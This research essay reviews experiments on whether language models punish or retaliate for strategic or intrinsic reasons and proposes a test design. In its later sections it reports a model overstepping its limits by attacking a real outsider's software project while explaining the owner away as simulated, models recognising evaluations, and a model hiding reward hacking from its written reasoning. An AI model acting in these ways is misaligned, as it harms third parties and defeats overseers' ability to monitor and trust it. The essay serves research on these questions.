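These experiments add evidence that the offender accepts the reason for the punishment. Message designs usually leave this out, because a target can read a reason without accepting it. But a reply that shows understanding is also close to an apology, and it suggests that the offender will behave better. On the website of SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Gollwitzer and colleagues report that victims were more satisfied when they saw a moral change in the offender and when they felt empowered. The satisfaction may also fade. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors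 of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, a review of research on crime victims, found only one study of whether the offender had acknowledged the wrong. In that study, acknowledgement made no difference to the desire for revenge several years later.

A victim may also be satisfied by an admission of guilt without having punished to get one. To link satisfaction to motive, an experimenter could randomly assign victims to four groups, then ask them the most they would pay to fine the offender. One group writes nothing. Another writes a complaint that the experimenter destroys. In a third, victims write the same complaint, and the offender learns only that the victim is angry. In the last, the offender also learns why.

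If victims who write a complaint that nobody reads are willing to pay less to fine the offender than victims who write nothing, writing has relieved them. If victims are willing to pay even less when the offender learns of their anger, that would mean they wanted to hurt him with words or to make their feelings known. If the amount drops again when he learns the reason for their anger, informing him matters to them, provided that they expect the reason to hurt him no more than the anger alone. A fifth group could add Gollwitzer's element by requiring the offender to state correctly what he did wrong before he gets paid. He would then have to understand the complaint, but he wouldn't have to apologize or promise to change.

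## How language models have punished in experiments

Researchers have given language models many of the games from the experiments with people, usually to test whether models can stand in for human participants. The experimenter describes the game in a prompt, the model replies with a choice, and the next prompt reports the result. Few of the experiments with models were designed to separate motives. The newest model given the option to punish seems to be Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results may not hold for later models.

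### Fines in public goods games

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen 2.5 models play a ten-round public goods game in fixed groups of four, with 24 groups per condition. The models ranged in size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. After each round, a model could assign up to ten punishment points to each of the other three players. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and removed 3 from the target. Teo told the models in the prompt that targets would not know who had punished them.

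| Model size (billions) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment received per token contributed | Correlation between punishment received and sent next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

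Punishment slightly lowered final contributions among models of every size, whereas it raised them by about 12 tokens in the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison. Three of the models punished generous players more than stingy ones, while the largest model mostly punished low contributors.

When a language model fines a low contributor, the fine fits deterrence, retribution and inequity aversion equally well, as it does when people play. Fines on generous players fit none of these motives and may instead reflect competitiveness or a misunderstanding of the game. Teo calls this pattern unstable because it changed with model size and prompt wording.

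The correlations in the last column are all near zero, which Teo interprets as a lack of retaliation. But the punishment prompt printed in the paper lists only the current round's contributions, not earlier fines. If the models saw nothing else, they couldn't have retaliated. Teo also counted unreadable answers as zero punishment, which would weaken any real correlation.

Teo also tested the effect of wording by keeping the costs the same but calling the points "punishment", "deductions", "fees" or just "points". Harsher words didn't consistently lower contributions, so Teo attributes the fall in contributions to the cost of the fines rather than the word's connotations. Still, the 14-billion-parameter model contributed 10.7 tokens in the final round when the prompt said "punishment" and 5.9 when it said "points", a larger gap than the punishment stage produced. With "fees", the 7-billion-parameter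 model contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than without any punishment. An experimenter who uses only one wording could therefore mistake a model's reaction to a word for a reaction to the game.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) also found that punishment did not help. It compared twelve models that anyone can download, with up to 32 billion parameters. Each unit spent on punishment fined the target three units. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models where this could be compared, by as much as 53% of the endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished.

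Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game shows that a model's refusal may not be punishment. Responders faced fixed offers from 10 to 50 points out of 100, with twenty games at each offer. Qwen1.5 and Gemma 2 refused nearly all of them, even though the offers went up to an equal split, which gives no reason for anger or envy. In a second version, a responder who refused received 40 points, so refusing earned more than accepting any lower offer. Only one model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason before answering, refused offers up to 37 and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. If a model's choices depend so little on its payoffs, its choices in the ordinary game are not evidence of vengefulness or forgiveness.

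### Rewards, managers and threats

When models can reward as well as punish, they mostly reward. Between January and March 2025, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran groups of seven copies of a model for 15 rounds. In each round, each copy chose whether to join a subgroup that allowed sanctions. Members got 20 extra tokens to spend on rewards or punishments. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token if it was a reward and removed 3 if it was a punishment.

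| | Punishments per reward | Share of choices to join the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in an earlier experiment | 1.66 | 93% in the final periods |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 59% |
| o1-preview | 0.08 | 48% |
| o1-mini | 0.60 | 28% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 0.22 | 43% |
| o3-mini, medium | 0.71 | 100% |
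| o3-mini, high | 0.88 | 70% |

The reasoning models in the last five rows, which work through a problem before they answer, cooperated less than the others. For example, o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer out of 20 in 69% of its decisions. The reasoning models also tended to punish more relative to how much they rewarded, and o3-mini's ratio of punishment to reward rose with its reasoning effort. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview only once each, while they ran most models five times. The ratio also doesn't show how much a model punished in total.

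Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether models that choose rewards over punishment understand deterrence. A model that understands it might still choose rewards because it predicts they will work better, or because punishing destroys other agents' tokens. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because agents always saw the sanctions and the cost of punishing never changed. The agents' labels also changed every round, so no agent could follow up a warning to a particular free rider.

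*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested six somewhat newer models in June 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, with five trials per condition. In most conditions one agent was a manager, who could pay to punish the others at a 1:3 ratio of cost to penalty. Grok contributed something in 16% of its decisions without a manager and in all of them with one. This shows that Grok responded to the threat of punishment, but it doesn't show why a manager would punish.

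Seyedin and colleagues also varied who saw the punishment. In their "hidden" condition only the target saw it, and in their "anonymous" condition the target saw a loss but no name or reason. The target always knew that money was missing, so neither condition is hidden punishment in the sense used so far. Seyedin and colleagues used the comparison to study the workers' honesty. For example, none of Grok's messages misstated its contribution when everyone saw the punishments, but 4.3% did when punishment was anonymous. The comparison could also help measure the communicative motive if it showed whether managers punished less when they couldn't give a reason.

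The prompt told every agent to maximize its own earnings, so a manager who punished without expecting a benefit would have gone against its instructions. Claude sometimes used punishment in an openly strategic way. Its private messages mentioned the consequences of punishment 13 times, always while it was campaigning to become manager.

### Third parties and reported feelings

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 agents based on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which they ran in June and July 2025. Each agent received the age, gender and psychological test scores of one of the human participants. It then watched 60 divisions of 30 points between two other players, from 15:15 to 20:10. Each time, it had 10 points of its own and could pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Before and after each choice,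 it rated how pleasant and how intense its feelings were.

All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models' rate of punishment jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14 and then stayed high, and cost affected it less. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

Punishing a 16:14 split widens the gap between the other two players from 2 points to 14, so a wish to make them equal can't explain the jump in punishment at that split. Envy is also an unlikely explanation, because an agent with 10 points punished far more after a 16:14 split than after an equal one, although it was 6 points behind the divider instead of 5. The models seem to have applied a rule that unfairness calls for punishment, which is closest to retribution. But the experiment didn't vary what the divider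 would learn, so it can't rule out a wish to be heard or to make the divider treat others better.

Liu and colleagues go further and argue that something like emotion drove the choices. Agents punished more when they reported more unpleasant feelings. To test whether the reported feelings caused the punishment, the researchers repeated the game without asking agents to report feelings, and punishment fell. The table compares the two findings, and I calculated its last column from the published regression coefficients.

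| | Correlation between pleasant feelings and punishment | Factor by which asking for reports multiplied the odds of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | −0.19 | 2 |
| o3-mini | −0.73 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.62 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.10 | 169 |

Among the four models, the better a model's reports predicted its choices, the less effect asking for them had. We might expect the opposite if the reports revealed a feeling that leads to punishment. Reasoning models may already consider feelings before they answer, so asking adds little. But this wouldn't explain why asking had such a large effect on GPT-3.5, whose reports hardly predicted its choices.

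A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written about feeling bad tends to make a choice that fits, because outrage often leads to punishment in the human writing it learned from. A model that had learned this pattern would react in the same way to Liu and colleagues' manipulation, although they think the manipulation rules out patterns inherited from training text. They also checked whether an unrelated maths task would increase punishment, but they report this control only for people. Prompting a model to report its emotions therefore gives good evidence that the request affects its choice, but weak evidence about why it would punish without the request.

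Models' verbal explanations have the same weakness. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), a DeepSeek-V3 agent paid $5 to punish an $18 to $12 split and cited its "high moral identity". The agent was playing an assigned individual, so it may have been repeating that individual's profile. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids self-reports by changing a model's internal activity to make it more or less forgiving. In one of its games, the model can pay to punish someone who took $15 too much from a shared pool. The experiment can show whether forgiveness affects punishment, but not whether an unforgiving model punishes to deter or to get even.

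### Punishing in public and in private

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, July 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to separating strategic from intrinsic punishment. GPT-4o agents watched a player keep all of $10 instead of sharing it. Each agent could pay $2 to take $6 from this player. The agent then played a trust game in which a newcomer decided how much money to entrust to it. In the public condition, but not the private one, the newcomer knew whether the agent had punished. The agents were told which condition they were in.

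More agents punished in public (64.8%) than in private (48.9%; p < 0.001). Cross and colleagues attribute the difference of 16 percentage points to concern for reputation, and the punishment in private to intrinsic motivation.

The first inference is reasonable, since only the newcomer's knowledge changed. The second doesn't follow, because hiding the choice from the newcomer removes only one strategic reason to punish. Cross and colleagues didn't separately vary whether the selfish player learned of the punishment, so an agent could still have punished to reform that player or to express disapproval. They also kept the ratio at 1:3. The 48.9% could therefore include punishment motivated by deterrence, communication or inequity aversion as well as retribution.

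The rates also depend on the personas that the researchers gave the agents. Each agent had a background and personality, and was prompted to describe how it weighed fairness against maximizing its own payoff. Without these personas, every GPT-4o agent punished, so the 48.9% may reflect the mix of personas more than GPT-4o itself. Cross and colleagues present their figures as predictions about people, for which a mix of personas makes sense, but studying the model's own motives would require the private rate without personas.

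### Retaliation in repeated games

Many more experiments have used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner defected just once. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tended not to defect first over 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random.

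Defecting in return isn't costly punishment. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other models played ten rounds against fixed strategies, with 30 runs per condition. A player who defected earned 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defected. A model that answered defection with defection therefore earned more in that round, and may only have been protecting itself. One strategy always defected, so retaliation couldn't change it, but a model's retaliation could count as intrinsic only if the model knew this.

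*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a case in which retaliation did cost an agent some profit. Two agents each chose a quantity and earned x × (15 − x − y), where x was the agent's own quantity and y was its rival's. Their combined profit was highest when each chose 3.75. When the experimenters raised the rival's quantity to 5.625, the agent chose 5, and when they lowered it to 2.5 a round later, the agent went back to 3.75.

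The most profitable reply to a quantity of 5.625 was about 4.7, so choosing 5 cost the agent only 0.1 out of a profit of about 22. Two selfish agents would also settle on 5 each, so this agent may simply have stopped cooperating. In the final round, after a smaller defection, an agent chose exactly the most profitable quantity. We would expect this if retaliation is strategic, but it is only one case.

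Jain and Kumar (2026), in *LUDOBENCH*, isolated the effect of a grievance more cleanly. They showed six models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout, 40 positions from the board game Ludo, once with a neutral history and once with a story of conflict with another player. The story of conflict measurably shifted the models' choices, and differences in position can't explain this because the board was the same. But the game was still going on, and the models could also use a hostile history to predict the rival's next moves, so a changed move could be a precaution rather than revenge.

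### Designs that researchers have not yet used

In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023), Chan, Riché and Clifton tested GPT-3 and UnifiedQA on an impunity game, using short stories in which someone could refuse an offer but the proposer kept their share anyway. They chose this version because they struggled to write convincing stories in which the proposer lost the money too. They had no ordinary ultimatum game for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much being able to hurt the proposer would affect the models' refusals.

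Experiments with a known last round are more common, but researchers have mostly used them to study cooperation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models over ten rounds. Some mostly cooperated even in the last round, some defected throughout, and others stopped cooperating near the end. Teo found no such drop in the Qwen 2.5 models, even when the prompt announced the final round. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a Qwen agent contributed nothing in round ten, citing "no more opportunities for future cooperation or punishment", and a Mixtral agent held back from punishing early on, citing the risk of "a cycle of retaliation". Both reasons are strategic, but neither shows whether models still punish when the game is about to end.

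The table lists the closest published experiment found for each of the designs that separate motives in people.

| Design | Closest experiment with language models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Impunity game | Chan and colleagues | An ordinary ultimatum game for comparison, and newer models |
| Private impunity game | None found | The whole design |
| Hidden punishment | Teo, and Seyedin and colleagues | Targets who don't learn of their loss |
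| Announced last round | Teo, and Affonso | A measure of punishment in that round |
| Offence chosen by a computer | None found | The whole design |
| 1:1 fee-fine ratio | Liu and colleagues, who varied the fee | A fine no larger than the fee (the closest was 15 points for 9) |
| Free message | Seyedin and colleagues | The same punishment option without messages |

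## Testing whether an AI agent's retaliation is strategic or intrinsic

An experimenter can combine most of these designs in one test. Suppose two AI agents process files for different clients and share 100 computing credits in each round. Processing a file uses one credit. One agent, the target, divides the credits and takes 60. The agent under test can then spend 5 of its 40 credits to cancel 15 of the target's. If it does, the target ends up with 45 credits, fewer than the 50 it would get from an equal division. The target can't retaliate, so an agent that wants to deter it won't hold back for fear of revenge.

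Retaliation pays for itself if it leads to even one equal division, which would give the agent 10 more credits. It can't do so in the last round, because no rounds follow. If an agent still retaliates in that round, in secret, and understands that doing so can't bring any later benefit, its retaliation is intrinsic.

### Choosing the cost and checking the rules

Punishment is costly only if the agent minds losing the credits it spends, and points in a game may mean nothing to a language model. Before any offence, the experimenter should therefore give copies of the agent the option of deleting 5 of their own credits and getting nothing in return. If none of 100 copies does so, the true rate is probably below 3%. If the credits matter, retaliation should also become rarer as the fee for it rises. GPT-3.5 would have failed this second check, since it punished more when the fee was higher.

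It's better for the cost of retaliating to come from the agent's work than from an instruction to earn as much as possible, because an agent given that instruction might refrain from retaliating only to obey it.

Next, the experimenter checks that the agent understands the rules. The experimenter can ask copies of the agent how many credits the target would lose, whether the target would find out, and whether another round follows. Different copies should make the real choice, because a question about secrecy could influence it.

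An agent that answers questions correctly may not use the information when it acts, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found at the UK AI Security Institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project. The project belonged to a real person uninvolved in the test, but the model called this person a "persona".

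The researchers later replayed the episode with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 statements indicating that the project's owner was a real outsider. With about four of these statements, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

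An agent may likewise answer that the target will never know, and then act as if the target will find out. The experimenter therefore needs to check the agent's choices as well as its answers. To test whether the agent takes account of the last round, the experimenter could offer it a tool in each round that costs 5 credits and saves it 10 in the next. An agent that takes account of the round number should buy the tool in early rounds but not in the last one. The purchase affects no other player, so generosity and anger can't explain the choice.

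Some models would probably fail this check. Teo's largest Qwen 2.5 model mostly ignored an announced last round, but still contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game's end was uncertain than when its length was fixed. Teo concludes that the model responded to the general type of game without working out what the current round called for. If such a model retaliates in the last round, we can't call the retaliation intrinsic.

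### The conditions to compare

In experiments on people, last rounds are hard to compare because groups that played under different rules have different histories by then. With a language model, the experimenter can save the conversation when the target takes 60 credits, then add different information about what happens next to separate copies of it. Järviniemi and colleagues did much the same when they changed the summary and let the model continue.

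The main comparison crosses open or hidden retaliation with continuing play or a last round. Four further conditions help to explain whatever retaliation remains.

| Condition | What retaliation could reflect |
|---|---|
| Open, play continues | Any of the motives |
| Hidden, play continues | Retribution, inequity aversion, private expression |
| Open, last round | Retribution, inequity aversion, private expression, communication |
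| Hidden, last round | Retribution, inequity aversion, private expression |
| Hidden, last round, computer makes the 60:40 division | Inequity aversion |
| Hidden, last round, target divides equally | Spite |
| Private impunity, last round: the agent can give up 5 credits, but the target loses nothing and never learns of it | Private expression |
| Open, last round, free message available | Retribution, inequity aversion, private expression, any communicative motive that the message doesn't satisfy |

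Confusion can produce some retaliation in every row, and spite can produce some wherever the target loses credits. The fair-target condition roughly measures both.

In the last-round conditions, the instructions should add that the target's conversation ends after the round and that its record goes to no other agent. Otherwise the agent might punish in the hope of improving how the target treats others. This is easier to arrange with AI targets than with people, who remember what they learned after the experiment ends.

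### Varying the wording and fixing the analysis

The experimenter should write perhaps 20 versions of the scenario and use all of them in every condition. The versions can differ in the setting, the agents' names, the order of the options and the word for retaliation, such as "cancel", "deduct" or "penalize". One correction for wording won't work for every model, because models react to wording differently. In Teo's experiments, competitive wording made small models contribute more and large ones less.

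Technical settings can matter as much. Teo had models play a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 in one compressed form and 44.5 in a less compressed one. The experimenter should therefore fix the model version, its numerical precision, the temperature (which controls how random its answers are) and the amount of reasoning before the first run.

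The experimenter should also decide on the analysis before collecting data. Eight conditions allow 28 pairwise comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about 1.4 of these would look significant by chance even if none of the conditions affected the agent's behavior. The plan should name the few comparisons that the conclusions will depend on, the number of runs, and how to handle unreadable answers and copies that fail the checks. If the experimenter wants to conclude that deterrence plays no part, the plan also has to specify how small an effect would be negligible.

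### An invented example

The following results are invented. The experimenter has run each of five conditions 400 times and counted how often the agent retaliated.

| | Target finds out | Hidden from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Play continues | 62% | 41% |
| Last round | 50% | 40% |
| Last round, computer makes the division | Not run | 12% |

Hiding the retaliation lowers the rate by 21 points while play continues. This removes both deterrence and communication. In the last round, where deterrence is already impossible, hiding it lowers the rate by only 10 points. If the wish to be heard is equally strong in both rounds, deterrence accounts for the difference of 11 points. The 62% then breaks down as follows:

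| Component | Calculation | Points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | (62 − 41) − (50 − 40) | 11 | 4.9 |
| Communication | 50 − 40 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Reaction to intent | 40 − 12 | 28 | 2.9 |
| Payoffs or confusion | 12 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Unexplained | 41 − 40 | 1 | 3.5 |

Hidden retaliation was slightly more common when play continued, but this unexplained difference could easily be due to chance. A large difference would suggest that the agent expected the target to guess what had happened.

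The deterrence estimate is the least precise because it combines the random variation of four conditions. A rate p measured in n runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances add up:

√[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.41 × 0.59 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 400] ≈ 0.049.

The estimated effect is 11 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the true effect could be anywhere from 1 to 21 points. An experiment of this size would fail to detect a real effect of 11 points almost four times in ten. The experimenter would need about 630 runs per condition to detect it 80% of the time.

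This calculation assumes the runs are independent, but a prompt's wording can affect all the runs that use it. Suppose each condition uses the same 20 wordings, with 20 runs per wording. The experimenter can estimate deterrence separately for each wording and treat the 20 estimates as the data. If wording made no difference to deterrence, these estimates would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. The standard error of their average would be 22/√20, or 4.9 points, as before. If the true effect also varies between wordings, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error rises to about 6.7 points, and an estimate of 11 points could be due to chance.

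With 20 wordings that vary this much, repeating the same wordings can't bring the standard error below 4.5 points, so adding new wordings is more useful. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, so 20 runs of one wording give little more information than one run.

If these results were real, most of the agent's retaliation would be intrinsic, because the rate was still 40% when the target would never know and no rounds remained. The 28 points that depended on the target's choice could be retribution or private expression, and the private impunity condition helps to separate the two. If 6% of copies gave up credits in that condition, private expression would explain about 6 of the 28 points, or somewhat more, since giving up credits there also widens the gap in credits. If 5% retaliated against a target that had divided equally, spite or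 confusion would explain about 5 of the 12 points in the computer condition, and inequality would explain the other 7.

If offering a free message lowered open retaliation in the last round from 50% to about 40%, that would support the estimate that communication accounts for 10 percentage points. The experimenter should also offer the message while play continues, because an agent might care more about being understood by a target it has to keep working with. Without that test, the calculation would wrongly count the extra retaliation as deterrence.

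All 400 runs come from one model, so the percentages don't divide a population into types, as they might with people. Teo found that a higher temperature spread a model's choices more widely around a single strategy but didn't reproduce the mixture of strategies found among people. A 40% rate may therefore mean that the agent is nearly indifferent between retaliating and not, in which case a slightly higher fee could almost end the retaliation. The hidden last round is therefore worth repeating at several fees.

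### How testing a model differs from testing people

Language models are trained on text about these games, so a model that recognizes an offer of 2 units out of 10 may give the well-known human response, regardless of what it would do in a real dispute. In the guessing game, Teo's largest model answered 44.44 at every temperature. This is 100 × (2/3)², so the model may have reproduced a familiar calculation instead of predicting the other players' guesses. People's first guesses average about 37 and vary widely.

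Unfamiliar settings, such as the file-processing job, make the agent less likely to recall a known experiment. The experimenter can also ask separate copies of the agent whether each version of the scenario resembles a known experiment and, if so, what usually happens in it. If the agent retaliates much more in the versions that the copies recognize, recall probably explains part of the result.

Assigned personas are another complication. Without them, GPT-4o always punished in the experiment by Cross and colleagues, even at a temperature of 1.0, which should produce fairly varied answers. When the researchers added a step in which agents considered what kind of person their partner was, agents entrusted 22% more money to partners who had punished selfishness than to those who hadn't. Without that step, they made no clear distinction. A test with personas and extra reasoning steps therefore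 measures the combined effect of the model and its prompts. An experimenter who wants to know how a deployed agent will behave should test it with the prompts it will have in use, then remove the persona to see how much of the retaliation the persona caused.

Most agents in these tests remember nothing from one run to the next. Unlike Crockett's punishers, a copy that sees only one condition can't compare games and guess that the researchers are interested in secrecy. But some deployed agents keep notes between tasks. Such an agent could remember who treated it badly and build a reputation, and a test without memory would miss any retaliation that depends on this. If the experimenter lets the agent keep notes, the announced last round must also be the agent's last dealing with anyone who could learn what it did.

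Agents may also doubt that their retaliation is hidden. A model can reasonably expect developers to record everything it does, and it may suspect that the target will see the record. As in tests with people, it can help to show the agent the exact report the target will receive and ask about its doubts. But an agent that trusts the report may still be trying to make an impression on the researchers. To address this, researchers can have a program count the choices and delete the text, and tell the agent so. The instructions have to be true, because later models may read about the experiment during training and learn to distrust such promises.

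### When the agent recognizes a test

Järviniemi and colleagues also placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs. In only 2% of runs did it mention in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Searching an agent's reasoning for suspicion will therefore miss cases in which the agent could have recognized the test.

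Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often but suspected a test more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether they were better behaved or just better at noticing tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posed a different problem because in 89% of runs it wrote that the results from its tools were fabricated.

Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse than usual if it thinks nothing is real, and better than usual if it thinks someone is testing its character. In a retaliation test, a model that doubts the target exists could be less likely to retaliate, because there would be nobody to punish, or more likely to, because retaliating would harm nobody.

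Suspicion distorts the results most when it is more common in some conditions than in others. "The target will never find out" sounds like a trap, so an agent may recognize the hidden conditions as a test more easily than the open ones. In the invented example, suppose a fifth of the copies in the hidden conditions recognize the test and hold back. Without this suspicion, the hidden rate in the last round would have been 50%, the same as the open rate, and the 10 points attributed to communication would disappear. The deterrence estimate would still be about 11, because suspicion lowers both hidden rates by a similar amount.

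The experimenter should therefore ask separate copies of the agent in every condition what they think the exercise is for, and compare their answers. Giving an ordinary reason for the secrecy also helps, for example that the billing system reports only monthly totals. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, checked whether models could tell test transcripts from records of real use. A retaliation test could include the same check.

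An agent's remarks that its target is simulated can be excuses, so dropping every run that contains one is not an easy solution. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the project's owner was real. All the invalid arguments they observed supported the conclusion that the owner was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, even though it was in use that year.

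Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. An agent set on retaliating might similarly decide that its target isn't real, and dropping those runs would remove some of the most determined retaliation. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model remarks that it is in a simulation, and cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76% of internal real-world use contained such remarks. It's safest to report the results both with and without the runs containing these remarks, and to name the main figure in the analysis plan.

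### Why written reasoning can't settle the motive

An agent can act on a motive without mentioning it, so what it writes before it chooses may not reveal its motive, even though reading this seems like a more direct test. A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any model that Google released, in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. By the end, words associated with cheating on tasks had become 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions had risen by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

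In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model continued to mention its shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure probably caused it to stop mentioning them. Training that discourages vengeful language could similarly lead an agent to stop writing that its target deserves to lose credits, even as it keeps canceling them. Anyone who relied on the agent's reasoning would then conclude that the motive had gone.

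An agent's written reasoning can also mislead when it gives a motive. Mythos 5's invalid arguments gave reasons for what it was already doing. Writing about a feeling can also change the agent's choice, as the large effect of asking GPT-3.5 for its emotions suggests. And an agent that honestly writes "this will teach them to share" might have retaliated even if no lesson were possible. We can't infer what an agent would have done in one condition from what it wrote in another.

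Written reasoning is still useful. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their safety team at Google DeepMind helped move the field away from the belief that such reasoning is often unfaithful. Järviniemi and colleagues call the reasoning crucial to understanding the incident at all. In a retaliation test, it is most useful for finding mistakes. If copies in the hidden last round write that they want to change the target's later behavior, they have either misunderstood the rules or repeated a stock reason, and the experimenter should find out which before calling their retaliation intrinsic.

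### Habit or goal

An agent that retaliates in a hidden last round may want the target to lose credits, or it may retaliate whenever someone treats it badly, with no goal in mind. Both count as intrinsic retaliation if the agent understands the situation. Experiments on people have the same problem, because people may bring habits from everyday life into the experiment. With an AI agent, the experimenter can change what retaliation achieves and see whether the agent stops.

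Suppose the target at first divides the credits equally in 80% of rounds that follow retaliation and 20% of other rounds. Later, it divides them equally in 20% of rounds whether or not the agent retaliates. The experimenter can tell some copies of the agent about the change and let others discover it, which shouldn't take long. A greedy division after retaliation is four times as likely under the new rule as under the old one (80% compared with 20%), so three in a row favor the new rule by 4³, or 64 to 1.

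An agent that retaliates to deter should then stop, while an agent that wants the target to suffer has no reason to. An agent that retaliates out of habit would also continue, at least for a while. To distinguish habit from a desire to make the target suffer, a second group of copies of the agent learns that the system now refunds the target's 15 credits, but that the target still responds to retaliation with fairer divisions.

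| What retaliation now does | To deter | To harm the wrongdoer | Out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms the target and improves its behavior | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Harms the target but doesn't change its behavior | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Improves the target's behavior but doesn't harm it | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Neither | Stops | Stops | Continues |

An agent that punishes to communicate with the target would also keep punishing in all four rows, as long as the target learns of the punishment. Offering a free message in every row would help distinguish this motive from habit.

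The experimenter also has to confirm that the agent has noticed the change. One way is to ask separate copies of the agent to predict how the target will divide the credits with and without retaliation. If the copies still expect retaliation to work, continued retaliation only means that the agent hasn't learned. Teo found that Qwen 2.5 models didn't adjust their contributions over the rounds as people do, so an agent may be slow to learn. If the copies correctly predict no improvement and the agent keeps retaliating, it is not doing so to improve the target's behavior.

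In the cybersecurity replay, Mythos 5 resumed in the middle of a plan, and information that changed its answers didn't stop the attack. An agent that has retaliated for ten rounds may likewise continue even when its prediction is correct. The experimenter should therefore also describe the new rule to fresh copies with no history of retaliating. If only the experienced copies retaliate, the earlier rounds have probably created a habit within the conversation. If both groups retaliate, the cause lies in the model's training or its standing instructions.

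### Hidden retaliation as a policy

Even a hidden last round doesn't remove one strategic reason for retaliating. Others may be able to predict what the agent will do, perhaps because they have read about the model or tried out a copy of it. If they know that it cancels credits whenever someone is greedy, even when nobody will find out, they have a reason to divide equally from the start. The agent then benefits from being disposed to retaliate, even though each act of retaliation brings it nothing.

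Suppose that a share q of targets can predict the agent and divide equally if they know it will retaliate. The rest always take 60 credits. An agent that always retaliates ends with 50 credits when it meets a target that predicts it, and with 35 otherwise. An agent that never retaliates gets 40 from everyone. Always retaliating pays if

50q + 35(1 − q) > 40,

which holds when q is above 1/3. Hiding the retaliation makes no difference to this calculation, because the prediction deters the target before it acts.

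This resembles the commitment hypothesis about human anger, but an AI agent may have more to gain from such a policy. Thousands of copies of one model can behave almost identically, so what one copy does in private is good evidence of what the others will do. A copy that recognizes this may retaliate in a hidden last round because it wants to belong to a group of agents that people and other agents don't exploit.

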